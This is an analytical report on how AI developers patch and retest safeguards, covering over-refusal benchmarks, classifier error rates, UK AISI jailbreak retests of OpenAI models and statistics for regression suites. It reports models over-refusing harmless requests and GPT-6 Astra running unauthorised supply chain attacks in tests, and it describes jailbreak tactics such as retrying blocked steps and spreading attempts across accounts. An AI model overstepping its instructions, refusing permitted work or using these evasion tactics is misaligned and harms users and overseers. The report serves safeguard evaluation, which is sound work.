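Both tests can show whether a patch has made a model more sensitive to alarming wording, but they are less useful for comparing current products. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the older over-refusal tests are close to saturated for the recent models it examines, so they do little to distinguish those models. Passing a test of obvious misunderstandings is also weak evidence of how a model handles a request that could serve either a researcher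 or an attacker.

The labels on a benchmark may not match a developer's policy. The same paper combined public refusal tests into a pool of 7,664 prompts and classed 1,149 of them, or 15%, as controversial. In machine-written tests, the models on the panel may also share a blind spot and approve a dangerous prompt. A model that correctly refused that prompt would then be penalized.

A single refusal rate may also not show which component needs a patch. On the harder part of OR-Bench, Anthropic's filter blocked Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4% of prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model could lower the combined 23.6% rate by at most 6.2 percentage points, and removing the rest would require changing the filter.

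Many researchers count refusals by searching replies for set phrases, which can give the wrong count. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway, while Opus 5 tends to decline more conversationally.

| | Refusals found by matching phrases | Refusals found by judging outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

Phrase matching makes GPT-5 mini appear to refuse almost five times as often as Opus 5, but the difference is less than twofold when replies are judged by what they did. The study of student defenders also relied on matching phrases, including misuse warnings, so it may have counted some useful answers with warnings as refusals. The study reports checking the method against human judgment, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

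Developers can also tune their systems to a benchmark. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that met a limit on OR-Bench, so a good score on it was no longer independent evidence that their filter would handle other harmless requests well.

### Measurements in chemistry and biology

Sharma and colleagues' classifiers barely changed the refusal rate on ordinary traffic, but they wrongly flagged far more specialist questions. The false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. Both sets are exam questions, so the difference probably reflects how hard it is for a small classifier to distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

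Because exam questions aren't typical of what people ask a chatbot, the team also collected 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase in general traffic. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since the team apparently didn't check each conversation for harm. These figures are for a design from early 2025 that Anthropic has since replaced.

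More recent evidence comes from *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a system for screening plans to edit genomes. The researchers asked three Claude models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous. The set included 362 harmless sequences and 482 related to toxins, chosen as safe stand-ins for more dangerous material. The models often declined to give a judgment.

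| Model | Harmless sequences it declined to judge | Toxin-related sequences it declined to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 136 of 362 (37.6%) | 399 of 482 (82.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 of 362 (6.6%) | 368 of 482 (76.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 362 | 0 of 482 |

Haiku refused none of the harmless sequences, but it also classified every toxin-related sequence as safe to allow, so its low refusal count reflects a failure to detect danger. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research prompts, likewise argues that ranking models by how often they refuse is misleading. Comparing Opus with Sonnet is more informative. Opus declined almost as many toxin-related sequences as Sonnet but less than a fifth as many harmless ones, which suggests that much of Sonnet's over-refusal was avoidable.

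However, few people send a chatbot raw protein sequences, and the researchers tested each sequence only once per model. They also didn't compare the refusals with Anthropic's policy, so some of Sonnet's 136 may be part of a deliberate safety margin.

Ali and colleagues report that their own rule-based screen refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. How much this proves depends on how different the plans were. If the true refusal rate is *p* and the plans are independent, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* plans is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

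$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Treating the 288 plans as independent gives a limit of 1.03%. But 280 of them were copies of one template with a different gene filled in, and the full set came from three templates. If each template counts as one independent test, the limit rises to 63.2%. Ali and colleagues report both numbers and make no claim about how often the screen would refuse legitimate plans in real use. A developer that tests a patch on hundreds of slightly reworded questions has the same problem, so finding no new refusals may be very weak evidence that the patch doesn't cause them.

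### How far better classifiers can help

Larger classifiers might lower the 26.05% error rate on graduate chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors than smaller ones with the same robustness to jailbreaks. But they compared the classifiers at only 20% robustness, while their finished system stopped over 95% of test attacks. The trend may be weaker at the stricter settings a real product needs.

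OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse is more direct evidence that a filter can become more accurate without missing more harmful content. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the classifier, which OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, flagged 48% fewer images in early tests and found the same number of abusive ones. Business Standard adds that the comparison was with OpenAI's existing system and that the number of abusive images found was "roughly" the same. Raising the old system's threshold to flag fewer images would probably have made it miss more abuse.

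The reduction in wrongful flags may be larger than 48%. According to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the new classifier's flags in a test on production images. Suppose the same rate applies in the comparison with the old system, and the old system flagged 1,000 images. The new one would flag 520, of which about 374 would show abuse. If the old system found the same 374, wrongful flags would fall from 626 to 146, about 77%.

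These are OpenAI's own early estimates. They show that the classifier finds as many abusive images as before, but don't measure how many both systems missed. The classifier also ranks images by risk for human review, where errors matter less than when users are blocked automatically. Still, the result suggests that wrongful flags can be reduced without missing more harm.

Better classifiers may not remove over-refusal in cybersecurity or biology, because the purpose of a request such as analysing malware depends on the person who sends it. By contrast, an image of child abuse is prohibited whoever uploads it, and the evidence is mostly in the image itself. Similarly, a chemistry exam question is harmless whoever asks it.

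Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about how a piece of malware works, and one of them plans to use the answer in an attack. A filter that sees only the question must either block all of them, including the 999 with harmless requests, or let the harmful request through. A more accurate text classifier would have the same limitation. Safe completion, which answers the question but leaves out the risky details, reduces the problem, but a defender who needs those details to stop an attack still doesn't get them.

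### Verified access

To treat the 1,000 people differently, the developer needs information from outside the conversation. Campbell recommends that the system handle authorisation as a signal separate from the prompt, so that permissions no longer depend on a sentence anyone can type. OpenAI's more permissive settings for vetted users follow this approach.

Suppose 600 of the 999 harmless users can prove who they are, and the attacker can't. The developer can answer the 600 and keep blocking everyone else. Wrongful blocks then fall from 999 to 399 without letting the attacker through. The classifier is no more accurate, but the developer has better information for deciding which flagged requests to block.

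BioFirewall shows how such a system might limit the risk. If its screen flags a plan for review, a verified user can proceed subject to that review, while an unverified user's plan stays on hold. If the screen refuses a plan outright, no level of access will release it, so credentials can't be used to get around prohibitions that apply to everyone. But Ali and colleagues have built only the rules for using credentials and leave checking them to someone else.

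If an attacker steals a verified account or works for an approved organisation, the settings meant for defenders will help the attacker too, so developers still need to monitor verified users. Users must also hand over information about themselves and wait for approval, which may come too late for someone whose server is already under attack.

Access rules can also exclude the people who most need access. Employees of large security companies can usually prove what they do, but this may be much harder for freelancers, hobbyists and researchers at little-known institutions. The messages in Scale's study came from students defending real systems with their organisers' permission, and most of them would not have qualified for a programme limited to established professionals.

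## Whether a fix covers more than the reported attack

A patch that stops only the attack in one report is hard to justify if it blocks thousands more harmless requests. An attacker can reword a blocked prompt or switch to another method, so the developer also has to test the patch against attacks that were not used to make it.

### Four retests

Suppose a red team reports a jailbreak with ten example prompts, and the developer retrains its filter in response. The developer can test the new filter in four ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

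| Retest | What the testers do | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Send the ten reported prompts again | The patch is running and stops these prompts |
| Variants | Reword the prompts and use the same method for other harmful requests | The patch covers the method, at least in the forms tried |
| Fresh search | Look for any way past the safeguards, knowing what the developer changed | People with similar skill, access and time would probably not get through quickly |
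| Outside retest | An independent body searches the configuration that the developer will release | The product itself, and not only a prototype, withstood people who gain nothing from a pass |

Every patch should pass a replay, but the pass proves little because the classifier may have memorised the ten prompts during training.

If the same language model writes the attack variants for both training and testing, the two sets will resemble each other and the test will do little more than repeat the training examples. Peng and colleagues avoided this in *Rapid Response* by testing the classifier on altered attacks it had not seen.

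In a fresh search, testers who know about the patch can look for what it left out. Finding nothing supports a claim only about the time they spent. Suppose a team would find a jailbreak every *m* hours on average, with discoveries arriving at random. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-T/m}$$

If the team finds nothing in 40 hours, *m* could still be as low as 13 hours, because a team with that average would find nothing in 40 hours about 5% of the time. A patch can therefore pass a 40-hour test and still have a weakness that the same team would typically find in two working days.

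A retest by an outside body is independent of the developer and checks the deployed combination of model version, filters, thresholds, system prompt and account rules. A patch that works in a prototype can fail in the product if some messages never reach the filter. But an outside body that only replays old prompts learns no more than the developer would, so it also has to search for new attacks.

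### Report, fix and retest in 2025

After each round of UK AISI's biology tests, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI attacked them again. OpenAI used a set of universal jailbreaks from UK AISI both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. That measurement mostly shows whether the monitors catch attacks OpenAI had already used to improve them, so UK AISI's later attacks are better evidence of whether the fixes cover new ones.

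By the end of the cycle, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks that evaded the whole system, but finding them now took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts triggered many moderation flags. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have been flagged and eventually banned before finishing such an attack. This is plausible, but the tests didn't measure it, because UK AISI worked without the risk of account bans. A real attacker might also spread the attempts over several accounts.

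Testing the whole product also revealed configuration errors that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier would not have fixed these errors, because the content never reached the classifier.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI produced a fix in one day. OpenAI doesn't describe retesting the fix, so its account doesn't show whether the fix stopped related attacks.

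### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

UK AISI next tested OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it also worked when the model carried out tasks over many steps.

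OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying the final version. The updates may have worked well, but the public had only OpenAI's assurance that they did.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much more heavily. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured as time on Nvidia's A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. The best jailbreak from this search completed 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks against the full system, and none after OpenAI added more protections. This replay doesn't show how a modified version of the jailbreak would have done.

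Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' decisions in real time. OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything they found before the July launch.

UK AISI had similar access and could also read the exact wording of the policy. It tested in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to its findings. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without weakening the model's skills.

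By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI had reported. Even if all of those mitigations succeeded, OpenAI described them only as fixes for known attacks. UK AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones, in effect predicting that the patched system would still be vulnerable.

Experts kept succeeding with a few hours of work, even alongside such a large automated search. OpenAI doesn't report which protections were in place during each of UK AISI's rounds, so some of the jailbreaks may have beaten versions that lacked the later fixes. Still, the result suggests that more computing power can't fully replace attackers who think differently, because automated methods may search one kind of attack thoroughly and never try another.

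### GPT-6 Astra and later models

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported separate results for old attacks, variants and new searches. Many of the cybersecurity tests used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

| Retest | Result |
|---|---|
| Replay of earlier jailbreaks | No material regressions, and no qualifying attack on ExploitBench |
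| Systematic variants of established attacks | No successful attack on ExploitBench |
| OpenAI's search for new techniques | More jailbreaks, which obtained help with developing attacks |
| Search by four private organisations | No jailbreak that met the criteria |

If OpenAI had stopped testing after the variants, it would have recorded no failures and missed the new jailbreaks. It has since added protections against these jailbreaks and says it is still testing them, but it gives no results.

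The private organisations' result is encouraging, though hard to interpret. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that the policy prohibits without making the model much worse at the task. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the testers spent, so their failure can't be used in the formula above to calculate a limit on how long a jailbreak would take to find.

The amount of automated testing for GPT-5.6 and Astra is also hard to compare. OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU hours for Astra, but this covers only part of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says that newer attackers, such as its GPT-Red model, can do more with the same computing power. Astra's lower figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI tested it less.

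SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio measured responses to a set of requests and did not search for jailbreaks.

The safeguards section of Astra's system card reports no jailbreak testing by UK AISI. UK AISI did test whether Astra would attack targets without permission, but the testers switched off the cyber classifiers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In another UK AISI test, published in December 2026, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network. The safeguards were disabled for that test too, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened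 cyber range* (2026).

Such tests show why safeguards matter, but not whether a patch to them works. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* quotes OpenAI's response to the December results. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections against risky cybersecurity requests. This is a fair reason not to treat the results as a measure of the public product, but it also means they provide no outside evidence for the stricter protections.

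### The argument that patching never finishes

UK AISI's repeated success raises the question of whether patching could ever produce a system without jailbreaks. The argument that it could not has three premises:

1. The space of possible attacks is open-ended.
2. Each patch covers only a limited region of that space.
3. Attackers can observe what a patch blocks and move outside it.

If all three hold, some attack will always remain, and attackers will know where to look for it.

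The space of possible prompts is too large to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token message can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. But many wordings may share one method, and a patch that recognises the method covers them all. In the dataset that Piet and colleagues studied, 76 templates accounted for about 3,000 jailbreaks. The argument therefore depends on an unlimited supply of methods, which is harder to establish.

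The best evidence for an endless supply of jailbreaks comes from experience. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Davies (2025) said that his team at UK AISI had broken every model it had tried to test. Over two years, the team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. This record makes it likely that the next system will also have a jailbreak, but it doesn't prove that the supply is endless.

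Each patch almost certainly covers a limited region, but repeated patching could still bring the share of attacks that work close to zero. If each patch removes a quarter of the attacks that still work, about 6% remain after ten patches, and the share keeps falling towards zero. But if the broadest fixes come early, so that the patches remove a quarter, then a ninth of what remains, then a sixteenth, and so on, more than half of the original attacks will remain however many patches the developer releases.

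Which pattern is closer to the truth depends on how well fixes generalise. A developer can block many known attacks at once. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 10.3% of a fixed set of jailbreaks for severe biology requests, and Astra withstood 98.2%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a smaller rise for cybersecurity, from 59% to 91.5%, and credits new training techniques. These gains come from a new model rather than a single patch. They are also weaker evidence about unknown attacks, and OpenAI's search still found some.

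The premise that attackers can observe a patch's effect is only partly true. Anyone who uses a product can see whether it answers, but outsiders can't normally see which component blocked them or how close they came to getting past it, although UK AISI and the private testers could. Each failed attempt may also add to the evidence against the attacker's account. The premise holds better for attackers who can tolerate losing accounts, and better still if a developer releases the model's weights publicly. Attackers can then remove the safeguards themselves, and Davies reports much less progress in protecting such models.

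The argument gives good reason to doubt that any version will be free of jailbreaks. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. Patches can still be useful, because a developer may only need to make an attack too slow or expensive to be worth attempting.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the earlier one in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the later one took over seven hours. In another comparison, one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm.

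Davies attributes the progress mainly to targeted work by developers, such as adding classifiers and training for robustness. In data from a public attack contest, models that scored better on a science test were only slightly harder to break. If he is right, developers can't rely on greater capability to make models safe, but their work on safeguards gains them time.

OpenAI argues that the effort required of an attacker grows especially fast in cybersecurity, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the effort rises exponentially if every exchange needs its own jailbreak. For example, an attacker who gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each step would have about a 0.003% chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step attack without being blocked.

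But an attacker who can retry a blocked step needs only about 111 attempts on average, and that number grows in proportion to the number of steps. If OpenAI banned the account at the fifth block, the attacker would have only about a 2% chance of finishing before the ban. The claim that the attacker's effort grows exponentially is therefore believable only if repeated failures have consequences.

A universal jailbreak avoids most of this effort because one method works at every step. This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and why UK AISI's findings for GPT-5.6 are serious. If someone spends 500 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, everyone else can use it without that work until the developer patches it. OpenAI's round-the-clock response programme for Astra could shorten that period, but only after the company learns of the jailbreak.

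### When several layers must fail

The other reply to the argument is that an attacker has to get past several layers in the same attempt. Suppose the model's refusals and the content filter each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. A patch that raises the filter's rate to 95% then halves the number of successful attacks, even though the model hasn't changed.

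This calculation works for attacks not designed to beat both layers. A skilled attacker keeps adjusting a prompt until both layers fail on it, so the failures are not independent. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 worked despite the layers, so multiplying separate success rates would have given a misleading estimate of the protection.

Layers can still help by making the search for a working prompt slower and easier to notice. In the 2025 biology tests, many attempts triggered flags before one succeeded. An attacker who needs hundreds of flagged attempts has to get past account enforcement as well as the model and filter. A direct test of this effect would leave account bans on and record how many accounts the red team loses before it succeeds.

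### Evidence that would settle the question

Expert hours are a useful measure because they still show differences between systems when every system eventually breaks. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that UK AISI found in December 2025 that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations. The published times for individual models are as follows.

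| Model | Time UK AISI needed | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in Davies's comparison | About 10 minutes | An attack that was already public |
| Model released six months later | Over 7 hours | Not described in detail |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | Cybersecurity requests supplied by OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Often within hours | Cybersecurity, with access to the monitor's reasoning |

These attack times show no clear increase after the early jump. Patches may have stopped adding much protection, but the safeguards could also have become stronger without the times rising, because UK AISI's methods improved over the same period and the subjects and the testers' access may have differed. Davies calls attack time a rough measure.

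A controlled comparison would separate the effect of better defences from that of better attackers. An outside body could recruit experts of similar skill and randomly assign half to the version before a patch and half to the version after it. Both groups would work in the same weeks, with the same tools, access and definition of success. The organisers would count the hours of people who found nothing, since leaving them out would make both versions look easier to break.

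Repeating this for each release would show whether the gains last. If every new version took three times as long to break as the one before, a search that first took six hours would take about 1,460 hours after five releases, or roughly nine months of full-time work for one expert. That would deter most individuals, though perhaps not a government. If the ratio between successive versions instead fell towards one, the patches would be stopping little beyond the reported attacks.

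The overlap between teams' findings would provide a second test. Suppose two teams working separately each find ten methods that defeat the same version. If eight are the same, the total number that such teams could find is probably about a dozen, and patching them one by one could make real progress. If only one is the same, the estimate rises to about 100, and fixing the 19 known methods would leave most of them unfixed.

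## Regression tests on fixed prompt sets

A patch can stop a whole family of attacks and still cause a regression, which is a failure in something that worked before the change. To find regressions, developers send a fixed set of prompts, called a regression suite, to the versions before and after the patch and compare the results.

### What a suite has to contain

| Part of the suite | Regression it can reveal |
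|---|---|
| Prompts from past findings | An old failure has returned |
| Prohibited requests in other categories | A fix for one subject has weakened refusals in another |
| Harmless prompts close to the patched subject | The system turns away more legitimate users |
| Ordinary tasks, such as coding or health questions | The model has become less useful in general |
| Requests in other languages | Behaviour has changed outside English |
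| Long conversations | Replies get worse over many exchanges |

Many of the prompts should be ones the old version handled correctly, since only those can regress. A set containing only prompts the old version got wrong can show improvement but almost nothing else.

The August 2026 updates to ChatGPT show why the suite should include long conversations, which can reveal regressions that tests of a single reply miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for those updates, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced. On a test that scores only the last reply in each conversation, the share of safe replies about self-harm barely changed, from 93.7% to 93.4%. In extended conversations with simulated users, it fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, which OpenAI reports as a statistically significant regression. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and said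 it would investigate the discrepancy.

Harmless prompts need separate scores for each sensitive subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that safe replies to the most severe biology prompts rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for its successor, GPT-6 Sol, while wrongful refusals of harmless biology prompts rose from 1.1% to 3.6%. OpenAI calls this a modest increase, though the rate more than tripled. A broader comparison on the same card shows the GPT-6 models refusing fewer harmless requests than earlier models, so a single overall figure would have hidden the change in biology.

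GPT-6 Sol also scored lower than its predecessor on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, falling from 57.0 to 53.2. Its answers were about 45% shorter and covered fewer of the points that earn credit. Nothing suggests that safety training caused the drop, but a test suite without ordinary tasks could not have detected it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports that unsafe replies fell by 8.14 percentage points on the main text test but by only 0.92 points on the multilingual one. The model card gives only the changes, not the rates themselves, so readers can't tell whether the improvement carried over poorly to other languages or the multilingual rate was already low.

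Developers also have to run the suite on the part of the system they patched. OpenAI runs its main safety tests on the model alone, without filters. This works for a retrained model, but the scores would stay the same even if a filter patch blocked thousands of harmless questions.

### Why totals hide regressions

If a model passes 900 of 1,000 prompts before a patch and 895 after it, the total has fallen by five, but more than five results may have changed. For example, 25 prompts that used to pass may now fail, and 20 that used to fail may now pass.

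McNemar's test looks only at the prompts whose result changed. If *b* prompts newly fail and *c* newly pass, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the patch made the model neither better nor worse overall, each changed prompt is equally likely to have moved in either direction, so *b* and *c* should be similar. In that case, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so developers often treat a higher value as significant.

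| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 900 | 900 |
| Newly fail | 25 | 25 |
| Newly pass | 20 | 5 |
| Passed after | 895 | 880 |
| McNemar statistic | 0.56 | 13.3 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance | 46% | 0.03% |

Patch A gives no evidence of an overall change, while patch B gives strong evidence of a decline. A test that treated the 900 and 880 passes as coming from two separate sets of prompts would give patch B a statistic of only 2.0 and miss the decline. The developer therefore has to keep each prompt's result, not only the totals.

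Patch A could still contain a serious regression. Suppose 12 of its 25 new failures concern self-harm, but only one of its 20 new passes does. The statistic for self-harm alone is 9.3, which is strong evidence that the patch made that category worse, though gains in other categories offset the decline.

A model's answers vary, so some prompts will pass in one run and fail in another even when the version is the same. The developer can separate these from real regressions by sending each newly failing prompt to the old and new versions several times. If a prompt about nerve agents always passed before and always fails now, the developer should investigate it regardless of the overall result.

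### How many harmless prompts are enough

A filter's acceptable false positive rate is often too low for an ordinary suite to test. If a filter blocks none of *n* independent harmless prompts, its true rate is probably below about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" approximates the formula that gave the limit for BioFirewall's research plans.

To support a false positive rate below 0.05%, the developer needs to run about 6,000 harmless prompts (3/0.0005) without a block. If the filter blocks one, the developer needs about 9,500. A filter with a true rate of 0.02% has about a 70% chance of blocking at least one of 6,000 prompts, so the developer should plan for a larger set. A perfect score on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest supports only a rate below 1.2%.

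The prompts also have to come from the population the claim is about. For example, testing a filter on six thousand questions about cooking and travel provides almost no information about how often it blocks questions from chemists.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's main published suite is its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations modelled on real use. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models handled badly, because those models had scored nearly perfectly on its earlier tests. Scores on the Production Benchmarks therefore don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

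The table shows the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy. In July, OpenAI published new scores for GPT-5.5 alongside those for GPT-5.6.

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5, as published in April | GPT-5.5, as published in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 97.1 | 97.9 | 94.0 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Harassment | 79.0 | 82.2 | Merged with hate |
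| Extremism | 100.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 94.3 | 86.8 | 100.0 |
| Self-harm | 98.7 | 95.9 | 91.7 |
| Violence, later renamed gore | 83.1 | 84.6 | 80.0 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 92.5 | 94.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6 | 94.1 | 93.8 |

In April, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six of the nine categories. The scores for extremism and hate fell the most, by 7.5 points each. OpenAI concluded that the new model performed on par with the old one and that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." The word "most" implies that at least one regression was significant, but OpenAI doesn't say which.

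OpenAI investigated the low hate score and found that it came from requests to translate text that contained prohibited content. Its policy allows such translations, so the test had counted GPT-5.5's correct replies as failures. The card gives no similar explanation for extremism.

### Nine tests at once

A suite with many categories will probably produce a false alarm somewhere. If nothing has changed and a developer tests nine independent categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is

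$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$$

One significant regression among nine is therefore weak evidence by itself. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the p-value for each category has to be below about 0.56%. The self-harm result for patch A would still be significant, because its p-value is about 0.3% by an exact calculation.

However, the stricter standard makes real regressions easier to miss, and in safety testing a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. It is often better to keep the 5% level as a first screen and retest any flagged category on new prompts. If the developer treats a regression as confirmed only when both tests are significant, the chance of a false alarm across nine categories falls from 37% to about 2%. The retest needs new prompts because the original set may happen to contain a few that are unusually hard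 for the new version.

In the part of its GPT-5.6 testing that estimates behaviour in real use, OpenAI uses a 10% significance level and states that it doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. With nine independent categories, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 61%. This is defensible for a warning system if someone follows up the warnings.

### What "not statistically significant" supports

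A result can fail to reach significance because nothing changed or because the prompt set was too small to detect the change. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these sets, so a reader can't easily tell which reason applies.

The extremism set probably has 53 prompts, or a multiple of 53, because every extremism score in the April, July and August cards matches a whole number of passes out of 53. If it has 53, GPT-5.4 passed all of them and GPT-5.5 failed four. The formula for McNemar's statistic is unreliable with so few changed prompts, but the exact probability is easy to calculate. If each of the four was equally likely to change from pass to fail or from fail to pass, the chance of all four changing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, which isn't significant at the 5% level. If the set has 106 prompts, the same scores would mean eight new failures and a probability of 0.8%, which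 is significant.

A set of 53 prompts can detect only large declines. If the old version passed every prompt, the new one must fail at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If GPT-5.5's true failure rate on such prompts were 7.5%, the test would miss the regression about four times in five. Four failures in 53 (7.5%) are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 18%.

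Later results make chance a less convincing explanation. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 100% on extremism, while GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models released in July all scored lower. The later models may be failing the same few prompts, so their scores can't be treated as independent confirmations. If they are failing the same prompts, a reviewer could tell whether the drop is due to chance faster by reading the replies than by running a statistical test.

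To claim that nothing important got worse, a developer needs to decide in advance how large a decline it would accept and then show that the decline is smaller. For patch A, the pass rate fell by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval running from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 0.8. A developer that would accept a fall of two points could approve the patch, but one that would accept only one point would need to test more prompts, even though the fall was not statistically significant.

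OpenAI reports a 95% confidence interval for every score on its fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra. For example, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol on severe violence is 43.2% to 53.3%. That width suggests the set has a little under 400 prompts, so readers can estimate how large a difference the test could detect.

A significant regression isn't necessarily serious. The share of safe replies to prompts about gore fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI named gore as the exception to otherwise similar results. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, doesn't mind a model producing gore that a user wants, but treats the result as a warning sign because a developer that can't control gore may be losing control of something else. The decline is a reason to look for the cause, though GPT-5.6 did about as well as GPT-5.5 or better in most other categories.

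### How companies report wrongful refusals

OpenAI's biology table gives a wrongful refusal rate for each model. Google instead publishes the change from one model to the next. Its test of "unjustified refusals" uses borderline prompts that the model should be able to answer safely. In the table below, negative numbers are improvements in both columns.

| Comparison | Unjustified refusals | Unsafe replies to text prompts |
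|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +5.32 points | −8.14 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash against Gemini 3 Flash | +0.8 points | −3.9 points |

Google DeepMind calls Flash-Lite's 5.32-point rise a slight regression and explains that the model is more likely to refuse sensitive topics to stay safe. Whether the rise is slight depends on the starting rate, which isn't in the card. If the old model wrongly refused 2% of these prompts, the new one refuses more than three and a half times as many, but if the old rate was 30%, the increase is less than a fifth.

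The smaller changes are also hard to interpret because they may be noise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* marks its 0.8-point increase as "non-egregious", and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a decrease of 0.08 points from Gemini 3 Pro. If Google ran each prompt once, 0.08 points would be a single prompt in a set of about 1,250. A change of that size is almost certainly noise unless the set is very large.

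Readers can't add up the changes across model cards to follow a longer trend, because Google revises its tests between releases and warns that the results aren't comparable with earlier cards. The summaries in the later cards are vaguer. Those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* describe unjustified refusals as low but don't give a rate.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of harmless queries in real traffic. This is an absolute rate, so a later model's rate could be compared with it directly if the mix of queries stayed similar. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks on Fable 5 is a relative change. It would reduce 1,000 fallbacks to 150, but it doesn't show what share of harmless biology questions still falls back.

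None of these forms gives enough information to run McNemar's test. A company would have to publish the number of harmless prompts, how many only the old version answered, and how many only the new version answered. These three numbers would not help an attacker.

### Changing baselines and graders

In July, OpenAI published new scores for GPT-5.5 but left the older models' scores unchanged from April. On violent wrongdoing, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4%, which is 0.6 points below GPT-5.5's July score but 4.5 points below GPT-5.5's April score. OpenAI says that it uses recent versions of older models and that its tests vary somewhat, but it doesn't explain the individual changes.

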